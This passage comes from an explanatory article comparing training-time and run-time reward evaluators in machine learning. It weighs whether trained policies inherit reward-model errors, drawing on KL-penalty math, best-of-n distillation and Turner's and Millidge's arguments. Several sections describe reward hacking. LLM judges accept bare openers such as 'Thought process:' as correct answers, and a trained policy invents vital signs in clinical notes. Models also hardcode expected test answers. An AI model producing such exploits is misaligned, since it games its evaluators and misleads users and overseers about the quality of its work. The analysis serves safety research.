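# Training-Time and Run-Time Evaluators: Do Learned Policies Keep the Errors of the Reward They Were Trained On?

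## Evaluators in training and at run time

In machine learning, an evaluator is anything that scores the outputs of another system. It may be a suite of software tests, a human rater, or a neural network trained to predict human ratings. Developers use evaluators at two points. A run-time evaluator works while the system is in use. The system produces several candidate outputs, the evaluator scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A training-time evaluator works only while the system is learning. Its scores change how the system behaves, and the finished system then runs without the evaluator.

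All evaluators make mistakes, and searching for the highest score tends to find the outputs that an evaluator scores too high. Researchers mostly agree on this, but they disagree about what happens to those mistakes when the evaluator is used in training instead of at run time.

The system that produces the outputs is usually called a "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores instead of correct answers. A policy takes an input and returns an output or, more often, a probability for each possible output. The language model behind a chatbot is a policy. It assigns a probability to every answer it could write to a question, and the software samples one. The base policy is the policy before anyone has optimized it against the evaluator.

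### Reward models and their errors

Some tasks allow an exact evaluator, such as a program that checks whether a sum is right. Nobody has a program that checks whether an answer is helpful, so developers train a reward model, an evaluator learned from examples of judgments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard recipe. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A neural network, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, scores both answers. Training then adjusts the network until the gap between the scores predicts the human choice. If the answers score a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a score 2 points higher than the other answer's gives about 88%.

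Every answer therefore has two scores. The proxy score is the number the evaluator gives it. The true score is how good the answer is by the standard the developers had in mind, which usually nobody can measure directly. The two should roughly agree on the kinds of answers that people compared, but less reliably on others. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use length as an illustration. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

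An exploitable error is one where the evaluator scores an output far above its true worth. Optimization pushes the system toward such outputs because they score highly. If a reward model instead underrates a good joke, the only harm is that the user misses it, because nothing pushes the system toward low scores.

Some exploitable errors are very simple. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run on reasoning questions in which a language model acted as the judge. The judge received the question, the policy's answer and a correct reference answer, and only had to decide whether the two answers matched. The run collapsed as the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments), consisting of openers like "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them, which the judge kept marking correct. When Zhao and colleagues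 tried such strings on other judges, two large open models accepted "Thought process:" as correct 60–90% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted bare punctuation in up to 35% of cases. After the training run exposed this error, they fine-tuned a judge on data that included 20,000 empty openings labeled as wrong, which brought its error rate on these strings close to zero.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the general term "reward hacking" for behavior that maximizes the proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. A related term, "overoptimization", refers to the stage at which more optimization still raises the proxy score but lowers the true one. Gao and colleagues measured this effect.

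### Extreme solutions

An older worry is that a very thorough search would find a solution that looks bizarre to the people who set the goal. The AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Edge instantiation*, an entry on the website Arbital, that for most goals anyone could write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution is of this kind and lies at an edge of the space of solutions.

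One of his examples is the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, meaning that it should pour in four buckets of water and then stop. If the score rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workplace. Each fix makes a different extreme plan score highest. If the agent may not move more than 50 kilograms of material, its best plan is to build other agents to do the carrying. If the score is capped, so that four buckets earn 1 and extra water earns nothing, the agent can still gain a little by having helpers refill the cauldron repeatedly, which raises the chance that it is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

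An extreme solution is an output that scores near the evaluator's maximum in a way its designers did not want. Yudkowsky's account is an argument about hypothetical advanced agents, with no experiment behind it, but two of its points bear directly on training versus use. A system can produce an extreme result if just one stage of its reasoning ranks options and keeps the top one, even if the other stages are modest. An agent may also look well behaved only because extreme options are out of its reach, until it becomes more capable or gets new options.

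### Selecting outputs at run time

The simplest way to use a run-time evaluator is best-of-n sampling. The policy draws n outputs independently for one input, the reward model scores each of them, and the software returns only the one with the highest score. As Lambert points out, this leaves the policy unchanged, so the next request starts from the same probabilities. "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use more computing power on each answer, often rely on related techniques.

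In *DiVeR* (2026), a robot policy uses the camera view and an instruction to propose N short sequences of movements. A learned verifier scores the proposals, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one.

In best-of-n sampling, a larger n makes the samples more likely to include a good output, but also one that the evaluator badly misjudges. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that naively scaling up best-of-n can make performance worse because of reward hacking.

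### Training a policy and removing the evaluator

In policy-gradient training, as Lambert describes it, the policy writes completions to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The training code subtracts an average for the policy from each score to get the output's "advantage". It then slightly adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The change in the weights is proportional to A · ∇ log π(y|x), where A is the advantage, π(y|x) is the policy's probability of writing y in reply to x, and ∇ gives the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability. This process repeats with new completions, often for thousands or millions of batches.

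Suppose four answers to one prompt score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The average is 0.5, so the update makes the top answer more likely and the bottom one less likely, but doesn't directly change the likelihood of the two in the middle. The update is the same whether the top answer is excellent or the reward model scored it 1 by mistake. The reward model scores only answers that the policy writes.

Many recipes also keep a frozen copy of the base policy and subtract a penalty from the reward as the trained policy drifts from it. Recent recipes for reasoning models often drop this penalty. When training ends, the developers release the policy without the reward model, so any influence the reward model still has, good or bad, is in the policy's weights.

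Many systems combine the two arrangements. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as very widely used and poorly documented, developers run best-of-n on a set of training prompts and then fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses. Other developers train with an evaluator and also use it at run time. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and grades it 0, 0.5 or 1, and used those grades as the reward for a model that writes proofs. For the hardest problems, the finished system also searches at run time, starting with 64 candidate proofs, running 64 verification passes on each, and refining the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. On the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, it scored 118 out of 120, against 90 for the best human. Mathematicians marked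 those proofs, so a lenient verifier can't explain the score.

In the same system, it is also unclear what would count as removing the evaluator, because taking away the separate verifier would still leave a trained evaluator in place. The proof writer's reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to an accurate assessment of its own work, and in the final searches a single model both wrote the proofs and checked them.

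### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers commonly measure how hard a policy has been optimized by its KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the base policy. This is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the optimized policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the optimized policy's outputs. The unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the optimized policy always gives an answer that the base policy gave one time in a thousand, the distance is about 6.9 nats.

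Best-of-n changes no weights, but the policy and the selection step together still produce outputs with definite probabilities, so the same measure applies. Its standard value is log n − (n−1)/n. To derive this, we rank all possible outputs by proxy score and call an output's place in the ranking u, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A single draw from the base policy is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging log(n·u^(n−1)) over that density gives the standard value. The value grows slowly with n, from about 1.8 nats at n = 16 to about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, the most samples that Gao and colleagues tried.

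Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula, which many earlier papers had assumed was exact, is an upper limit on the distance. It is accurate when each output is so improbable that n draws almost never repeat one, but it overstates the distance when a few outputs have most of the probability. For example, if the policy is a fair coin and the reward model prefers heads, best-of-n sampling can move the policy by at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats, however large n is.

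### An example with three answers

Suppose that a base policy can give only three answers to a certain question.

| Answer | Probability | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 0.399 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 1 | −1 |

The reward model scores the good and poor answers correctly. Its one exploitable error is in its score for an answer that users get once in a thousand requests if they take a single answer each time.

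With best-of-n, nothing outscores the exploit, so the user gets it whenever it appears among the n draws. Each draw has a 0.1% chance of producing the exploit, so the user gets it with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

| n | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
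| 1,000 | 63% | 0.82 | −0.45 |

A little selection clearly helps, because the poor answer hardly ever wins with half a dozen draws. The average true score peaks at n = 6, then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. By n = 1,000 the user would be far better off with no evaluator. The reward model is the same at every n, but more draws are more likely to include the answer it overrates. (With only three possible answers, the formula for KL distance gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000, but the true figure is about 3.9.) The numbers are invented, and a real policy has a vast number of possible answers and a reward model with many errors of different sizes.

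Suppose the developers use this reward model in training instead. They run policy-gradient updates against its scores, then remove the model and return one answer per request. Does the trained policy keep the reward model's error and produce the exploit more often than the base policy did? Does using the reward model in training lower the risk of extreme solutions, or only change when they appear?

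One view is that training against an evaluator performs the same search as using one at run time, only earlier, so the errors carry over. Another is that a policy running alone may keep some bad behaviors the evaluator rewarded but does not search for further errors, so the risk of extreme solutions falls. A third is that training can produce a policy that itself predicts what an evaluator would reward and acts on that prediction, in which case the search may continue after the developers remove the evaluator.

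## The view that training does the same search earlier

Suppose the developers in the three-answer example train their policy until no change would improve its score on the training objective. A formula gives the resulting policy, and a run-time evaluator can produce the same answers with the same frequencies. This is the best case for the view that moving the evaluator into training changes only the timing.

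### The optimum of training with a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy q that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q ‖ π)

Here π is the base policy, r(y) is the proxy score of output y, and E_q is an average over the outputs of q. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the policy move far from the base policy for a little more reward.

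The best policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

q*(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. Writing out the KL distance in J and collecting terms gives J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ q*). The first term is the same for every policy. KL distance is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is largest when q equals q*.

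This formula does not include the true score. Overrating an output by d multiplies its odds relative to correctly scored outputs by exp(d/β). With β = 0.1, overrating it by half a point multiplies those odds by about 148.

For the three-answer example, where the exploit starts at 0.1%, the formula gives these policies:

| β | Good | Poor | Exploit | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
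| No training | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.6% | 0.4% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.4% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | under 0.1% | 97% | 0.99 | −0.96 |

As with best-of-n, a little optimization helps, but too much does serious harm. The harm also sets in abruptly, because the ratio of exploits to good answers is (0.001/0.6) · exp(0.5/β). Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the exponential, raising it from about 148 to about 22,000. At β = 0.1, the trained policy produces the exploit about 200 times as often as the base policy, with no evaluator running.

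### The same answers with the evaluator present

Software can also sample from q* at run time, using the untrained base policy and the reward model. It draws answers until it keeps one, keeping each with probability exp((r − 1)/β), where 1 is the highest possible score. At β = 0.1 it keeps every exploit, one in 148 good answers and one in about 22,000 poor answers. The answers it keeps have the same distribution as the trained policy's, 80% good and 20% exploits, so a user who saw only the answers couldn't tell which method had produced them. Sampling this way takes about 200 draws per answer.

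Less wasteful methods come close to q*. "Soft" best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes how its output approaches q* as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes ordinary best-of-n with a randomly chosen n. If the base policy's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this method needs at most 0.007 nats more KL distance than q* to reach the same average proxy score.

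On this account, the two arrangements differ mainly in who does the search and when. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) treats run-time selection and fine-tuning as two ways of reaching the same target distribution. Fine-tuning does the search during training, while run-time selection repeats it for every input. Doing the search in advance is called "amortization".

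A calculation with a real language model shows how large the shared error can get. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) gave a model trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. The model could reply only with the correct answer or the user's, and it chose the user's 3.1% of the time. They then calculated q* with a penalty strength of 0.25, using scores from a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, and the error rate rose to 37.7%. Because they calculated this policy instead of training it, the figure applies equally to a perfectly trained policy and a perfect run-time sampler.

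The same team also trained an actual policy, on a different task. A small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and another model judged how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, and so overrated notes containing invented ones. The researchers first tried to repair the judge, using a stronger model's labels on eight of the policy's ordinary notes, but such notes rarely showed the problem. They then trained the policy on pairs of notes that the judge had ranked. After 128 updates, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs had risen from 1.6% to 19.8%, and the stronger model's rating of the notes' quality had fallen from 0.651 to 0.563.

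When Dandapanthula and colleagues chose the eight notes to include the kind that optimization would favor, the share ended at 1.0% and quality rose slightly, to 0.658. The training was otherwise the same, so the fabrication came from the judge's error, and it appeared in the policy's own writing. This is fairly direct evidence that the error does not disappear when the evaluator is removed, although the quality ratings came from a language model, not physicians.

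### Distilling best-of-n into a policy

Some developers move the search into training on purpose. In best-of-n distillation, they train a policy to produce in a single sample what best-of-n would have selected. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method for this in *BOND* (2024), because best-of-n gives good results but requires n samples for every answer.

The method ranks an answer by sampling other answers to the same prompt from the base policy, 16 in one experiment, and calculating the fraction that score no higher. Training then combines imitation of the winners of best-of-n draws with a policy gradient that uses this rank as the reward and includes a KL penalty. On a summarization task with n = 8, the combination brought the policy's distribution closer to that of best-of-n, as measured by KL divergence in both directions.

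Best-of-n is an optimum of the kind derived above, for a modified reward. The density n·u^(n−1) of the winner's place u in the ranking equals n · exp((n−1) · log u), which is the formula for q* with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n−1). Best-of-16 therefore corresponds to a penalty strength of 1/15. Sessa and colleagues prove a version that also allows for repeated answers. *Faster WIND* (2024), a later paper on speeding up this kind of distillation, similarly reports that best-of-n comes close to maximizing how often the reward model prefers the new answers to the base policy's, under a small KL penalty.

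Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks makes a policy harder to corrupt than ordinary reward training does. This is plausible, because if the reward model gives an exploit a score of 100 instead of 1, its rank stays the same, and so does the training signal. But if the exploit ranks first, best-of-n still selects it, and a policy that faithfully copies best-of-n learns to produce it too.

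A more recent system moved the search into training for speed. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a live voice assistant for which best-of-n was too slow. A selector can only compare finished replies, so the assistant could not start speaking before its reply was complete. The developers took the assistant's lowest-scoring turns from real conversations, sampled alternatives, scored these with a learned value model, and trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. The trained assistant writes one reply and can speak it as it writes.

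### When ordinary training and best-of-n agree

Best-of-n depends only on how the evaluator ranks the answers, but ordinary reward training also depends on the size of the scores, so its optimum is not generally the same. In the three-answer example, best-of-220 happens to nearly match the trained policy at β = 0.1, returning the exploit 19.8% of the time and the good answer 80.2% of the time. If the reward model gave the exploit a 2 instead of a 1, best-of-220 would not change, but the exploit's share under the trained policy would rise from 20% to 99.98%. When the evaluator makes a gross error, training on it can therefore give worse results than using it at run time.

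Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the two methods converge under strict conditions. The base model must draw every token independently from the same distribution, and the reward must be a sum of per-token rewards. Training may move the policy by δ nats per token, or mδ nats for an answer of m tokens, and best-of-n takes n = exp(mδ) draws. As m goes to infinity, the KL distance per token between the two output distributions goes to zero, though the total distance need not.

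Real language models condition each word on the previous ones, and the number of draws quickly becomes impractical. At δ = 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 draws, and one of 1,000 tokens needs about 10^43. Still, the agreement does not seem to hold only in the limit. In numerical trials with random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, Yang and colleagues found a total distance of at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, the distance stayed below 0.5 nats.

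Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, removed the least realistic condition by letting each token depend on a fixed window of earlier ones. Their proof still requires the reward to be a sum of local contributions, which suits a penalty for repeating words better than a judgment of whether a whole argument is sound. They also showed that for single-token outputs, the two distributions match exactly only if the proxy score is a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the rank, which is the reward from *BOND*.

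### Why training may search further

So far the two arrangements have had the same amount of optimization. In practice, training may get much more of it.

Take an exploit that the base policy writes once in a million answers. A user who gets the best of 16 draws has about a 1 in 62,500 chance of seeing it. A training run with 10,000 batches of 1,000 answers draws 10 million, so even if the policy never changed, the exploit would turn up about ten times on average, and at least once with a probability of 99.995%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

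That comparison makes run-time selection look slightly safer than it is, because it sets a whole training run against a single request. A product that answers 10 million requests with best-of-16 makes 160 million draws and shows users the exploit about 160 times. More importantly, best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, so the chance per draw stays at one in a million. In training, a high score makes the exploit a little more likely on the next batch, so it is drawn more often and reinforced by further updates. A single draw may have too little effect to start this loop, which also needs an exploit that works on many prompts. The empty openers that Zhao and colleagues found did work on many prompts.

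Repeating a modest step has a similar effect. Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of N draws from a policy that already reproduces best-of-N is equivalent to best-of-N² from the original, and that M rounds give best-of-N^M. Their iterative method uses this by repeatedly distilling best-of-N with a small N. If every round were exact, twenty rounds of best-of-2, which is an ordinary amount of training, would match a single selection among 1,048,576 draws, far more than anyone would run per request. The one-in-a-million exploit would then make up about 65% of the answers.

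KL penalties can compound in the same way. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes that the tilt toward high rewards can accumulate if developers keep replacing the reference policy with a newer one. The exponentials multiply, so ten rounds at β = 1, each penalizing only the distance from the previous round's policy, produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In the three-answer example, the first round would raise the exploit's share from 0.1% to 0.2%, which looks harmless. The share would reach 20% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty.

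### Selection for the wrong thing

The argument does not depend on this particular formula. The alignment researcher Alex Turner holds that a system trained with an evaluator need not care about evaluations afterwards, and so has no reason to look for the evaluator's errors. Critics reply that however a very capable system works internally, its plans must be strongly selected for something, or they would not be effective. They argue that if the process that determines what the plans are selected for is even slightly wrong, strong selection will produce bad outcomes, whether it happens in training or at run time.

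One of their examples is an agent whose developers want it to make diamonds. During training, the developers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the plan that produced the pictures. The agent comes to favor plans that lead to pictures. After training, nobody is scoring the agent and it has no interest in fooling anyone, but it uses all its abilities to pursue the wrong result. It doesn't help much if the agent considers only two or three plans at a time instead of searching through all possible ones, because the same training produced the process that suggests those plans.

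The critics also argue that both designs face the difficulty of evaluating plans accurately, and that removing the evaluator after training doesn't avoid it. If developers can't reliably tell good plans from bad ones, they will reward the wrong behavior in training, and if they can, they already have an evaluator that is safe to use at run time.

This last step is weaker than the rest. An evaluator that is right in 80% of cases might be enough to teach a policy roughly the right behavior, while a thorough run-time search might need one that is right more than 99% of the time, because the search can go wrong if it finds even one case the evaluator misjudges. The diamond example shows that a mistaken reward can do harm after the evaluator is no longer in use, but not that the agent will discover mistakes that training never rewarded, which is the point Turner cares about most.

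### What the equivalence takes for granted

The claim that the errors are identical is based on the assumptions that training reaches the optimum and that the policy can represent it on every input.

The optimal policy gives every overrated output its full share of probability, even outputs that would never be sampled in training. If the base policy wrote the exploit once in a trillion answers, the formula at β = 0.02 would still assign it a probability of about 11%. A policy can't be rewarded for an answer it has never written, so real training may stop well short of this optimum. Dandapanthula and colleagues list the assumption of an exact optimum among the limitations of their theory. Best-of-n with a practical n would also miss such an exploit. Since neither method reaches the optimum, we can't learn much from that optimum about how their actual errors compare.

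Representing q* is harder because a language model writes one token at a time. To follow q* exactly, it would need, at each token, the average of exp(r/β) over every way of finishing the answer. The number of possible endings grows exponentially with the remaining length, and Khalaf and colleagues describe the calculation as computationally prohibitive. A run-time selector avoids the problem because it scores complete answers. A trained policy has to rely instead on patterns it can detect early in an answer that usually lead to a high score.

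For empty openers the shortcut is trivial, since the same few words work everywhere. But suppose a proof checker fails to detect one unusual gap in the argument for one particular theorem. A run-time search that tries thousands of proofs of that theorem may produce one with that gap by chance. A policy working alone would have to have learned in training how to create such gaps, and then apply this to a theorem it had never seen. The two arrangements are therefore most likely to share errors that recur in the same form across many inputs. When an error is specific to a new input, the formula predicts the result of a long run-time search better than it predicts what the trained policy will write.

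## The view that a policy run alone does not search for the evaluator's errors

Unlike best-of-n sampling, a trained policy running alone doesn't score or compare candidate answers. It may repeat mistakes that earned high scores in training, but it has no separate part that searches for new ones. In late 2022, alignment researchers Alex Turner and Beren Millidge both based arguments on this difference. Turner's is about what an agent is trying to achieve, and Millidge's is about what it computes.

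### Grader-optimizers

Turner was criticizing a common design for safe AI in which an actor proposes plans and a grader estimates how good each plan is, for example by predicting how many diamonds it would produce. The designers try to build a good grader and to make the actor care about getting high grades.

Turner calls an actor with this motive a grader-optimizer and argues that the design fails even if the training works as intended. A plan that fools the grader gets a high grade, so an actor that cares only about grades has a reason to look for one.

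Wanting a high estimate of diamond production is different from wanting diamonds in a slightly wrong way. Turner compares two people who are obsessed with diamonds, one with pink ones and the other with white ones. If both became vastly more intelligent, both would still make diamonds. An AI that wanted a high estimate might make none, because it may be easier to confuse whoever makes the estimate than to make diamonds.

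The definition is narrow. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with their brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader, but is not a grader-optimizer. They would be one if their only goal in life were to find the plan that sounded most fun, whether or not it turned out to be fun. The grader doesn't have to exist physically. It could be whatever Albert Einstein would say about a plan after thinking it over, and an agent could still search for plans that would mislead him. So Turner is not talking about agents that break into a computer and change their grades.

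This rests on a statistical effect called the optimizer's curse. Anyone who picks the highest of several imperfect estimates tends to pick one that is too high, and the problem grows with the number of options. Turner accepts that nobody escapes it completely. A researcher choosing among three projects may reject the best one because of a bad mood, but this does little harm. A search over all possible plans, however, will find the worst error anywhere in the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor.

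Turner allows some exceptions. If the agent has only a few possible actions, the problem should be mild. If the grader approves only a short list of plans that people already know to be good, there is nothing to exploit. But then the agent can't come up with anything its designers couldn't have specified themselves.

### The two children

Turner's main illustration is a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She can make him care about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which produces "evaluation-child". Or she can make him care about working hard and behaving well, which produces "value-child".

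At first both boys study. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly rates plans that involve him a little higher. As evaluation-child gets better at predicting her ratings, he spends less time working and more time near the gym. Once he is much smarter, he works out how she judges plans and finds stranger flaws. Perhaps if he writes a certain series of scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Since he has no interest in schoolwork for its own sake, he stops studying and starts scribbling on the blackboard.

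Value-child also makes plans and compares them. In Turner's example, he arrives at school and meets friends who are talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in math class and learn less, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He chooses the plan that leads to more learning, and any high rating he gives it is a by-product. A plan that only made him feel he had worked hard would not appeal to him.

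One reader asked what would happen if value-child read some popular neuroscience, decided that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asked a friend to operate. Turner agreed that value-child could make this kind of mistake, which would be a case of overrating a plan. Someone could also fool him by feeding him misleading information. Even one of his own desires might distort his judgment, as when a person who wants a gold-plated laptop dwells on how the purchase would help the economy. Turner claims only that value-child does not look for such errors and would avoid them if he foresaw them, whereas evaluation-child seeks them out.

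### How reward changes a policy

Turner argues that training with rewards need not produce evaluation-child, even though it favors whatever scores highly. He says that reward "chisels" thinking into the agent. In a policy-gradient update, the score only multiplies the change in the weights, and the policy doesn't need any concept of a score for this to work.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to that action, such as recognizing trash or reaching for it. Later the robot may learn what the button does, but Turner sees no general reason for it to press the button itself. Doing so would train it to press buttons, and less trash would reach the bin. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. They know the drugs would feel good, but they care about other things and don't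 want to become people who don't.

An agent selected for high reward does not necessarily want reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who care about nothing else.

The red object example both helps and hurts the view, though. A robot that cares about red objects won't try to fool its evaluator, but it also hasn't learned what its developers intended.

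### From motives to trained policies

Turner said that using grades in training is not grader-optimization, and had no objection to using a grader to teach an agent to care about diamonds. Turner objected to giving an agent the motive of getting high evaluations. We can conclude that moving an evaluator into training makes extreme solutions less likely only if we also assume that training on the evaluator's scores does not usually create that motive.

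*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a later essay that largely agrees with Turner, claims more cautiously that running a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize the reward function. This is easy to accept, but it is much weaker than the claim that running such a policy usually does not produce such a system.

Even if the premise is granted, the argument doesn't imply that a trained policy is free of the evaluator's errors. In the experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the judge overrated clinical notes with invented vital signs, and training made the policy invent more of them, which didn't require the policy to want high ratings.

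Turner has since become less sure of the premise. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner withdraws the 2022 argument that wanting reward could become an agent's main goal only if it began early in training, when the agent would not yet know what reward was. Before reinforcement learning starts, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it, so thoughts about getting reward may be present from the beginning, and updates can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

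The same essay distinguishes wanting reward from finding unintended solutions. A model that hardcodes the expected answers to software tests, instead of writing the program, gets a high score in a way nobody wanted. Turner says this happens often but doesn't show that the model wants the score itself. Even a model that writes about getting "higher reward" may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well.

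One reader replied that models like OpenAI's o3 fall somewhere in between. They seem to aim to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant, and they sometimes do strange new things at run time that training never rewarded. This is a serious difficulty for the view, because a model that aims to pass whatever test it faces can find new flaws in new tests even if it does not seek reward.

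### Direct and amortized optimization

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Millidge makes an argument that doesn't depend on motives. It distinguishes two ways to solve a problem. A direct optimizer searches for the best solution afresh each time. An amortized optimizer learns a function from many solved problems and applies it to new ones. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but each use takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses.

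Millidge writes out the two objectives for statistical inference. For a system that chooses outputs, they become:

Direct: y*(x) = argmax_y r(x, y)

Amortized: φ* = argmin_φ E_(x, y*)∼D [ L(y*, f_φ(x)) ]

The direct optimizer runs a new search for each input x to find the output y with the highest score r. The amortized optimizer has a dataset D of inputs paired with good solutions y*. It adjusts the weights φ of a function f to bring the function's outputs as close as possible to those solutions, with L measuring the average error. For a new input, it only has to calculate f_φ*(x), where φ* is the trained weights.

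Policy-gradient training has no list of correct solutions, but Millidge still classes it as amortized, because the reward serves only to update a function. Leaving out any KL penalty, its objective is to maximize the following quantity:

E_x∼D E_y∼π_φ(·|x) [ r(x, y) ]

Here D contains only the training inputs, and the evaluator r appears only inside an average over them, so running the finished policy on a new input does not involve r.

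In chess, a program that searches through possible moves needs only the rules and a lot of computing power. With more computing power, it can search further ahead and may find a move nobody has ever played. An amortized player, by contrast, would have to learn from millions of games. Once trained, it produces each move in a single pass through the network, so it can't use extra computing time.

Millidge infers from this that a direct optimizer with enough computing power can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior. An amortized system should stay closer to what it did before, because its behavior on unfamiliar inputs depends on how well the network generalizes. Using more computing power in training fits the network more closely to the solutions in the data. If dangerous outputs are improbable in that data, a closer fit should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that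 the network generalizes wrongly.

One of Millidge's examples is asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 on how to align AI. No such book is in the training data, so a more accurate model of that data would only be better at writing what people today might guess the book says.

Dai and Du also describe fine-tuning as amortized search, but stress that it aims at the same distribution as run-time selection. This does not contradict Millidge's argument, which is about unfamiliar inputs, where the function has to extrapolate and the search does not. On inputs like those in training, a well-trained function may return roughly what a search would have found.

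Readers of Millidge's essay made two criticisms that seem fair. The first is that almost any behavior, including a dangerous agent's, can count as modeling a distribution. The safety comes from the limited generalization of current networks, and future networks may generalize much further. The second is that researchers can predict how performance improves on familiar kinds of data, but they can't list all the unfamiliar inputs a system might meet, so they can't easily say how far its behavior will stray on those inputs.

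Millidge also never expected advanced AI to be purely amortized. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo already used learned networks to guide a search, and people seem to act partly on habit and partly by planning. In 2025, Millidge described purely amortized models as the easy case for alignment in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself). Millidge wrote that online reinforcement learning was now creating hybrids of amortization and search.

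The remedy proposed there is to test a system repeatedly while it keeps learning and to correct it whenever it drifts. Millidge compares this to steering a rocket toward Mars instead of trying to launch it at exactly the right angle. This would be a sensible precaution, but evaluators would never be permanently removed from the system, and errors in the tests could misdirect later updates.

### Whether the conflict has only moved

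Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that Turner had only hidden the conflict by leaving the programmer out of the account. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and trains an AI to value them directly. The AI's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's. When the AI finds a clever way to make what it considers diamonds, it sees only a good idea, even though the programmer sees an exploit. With a grader, the same mismatch arises between the programmer's idea of a diamond and the grader's.

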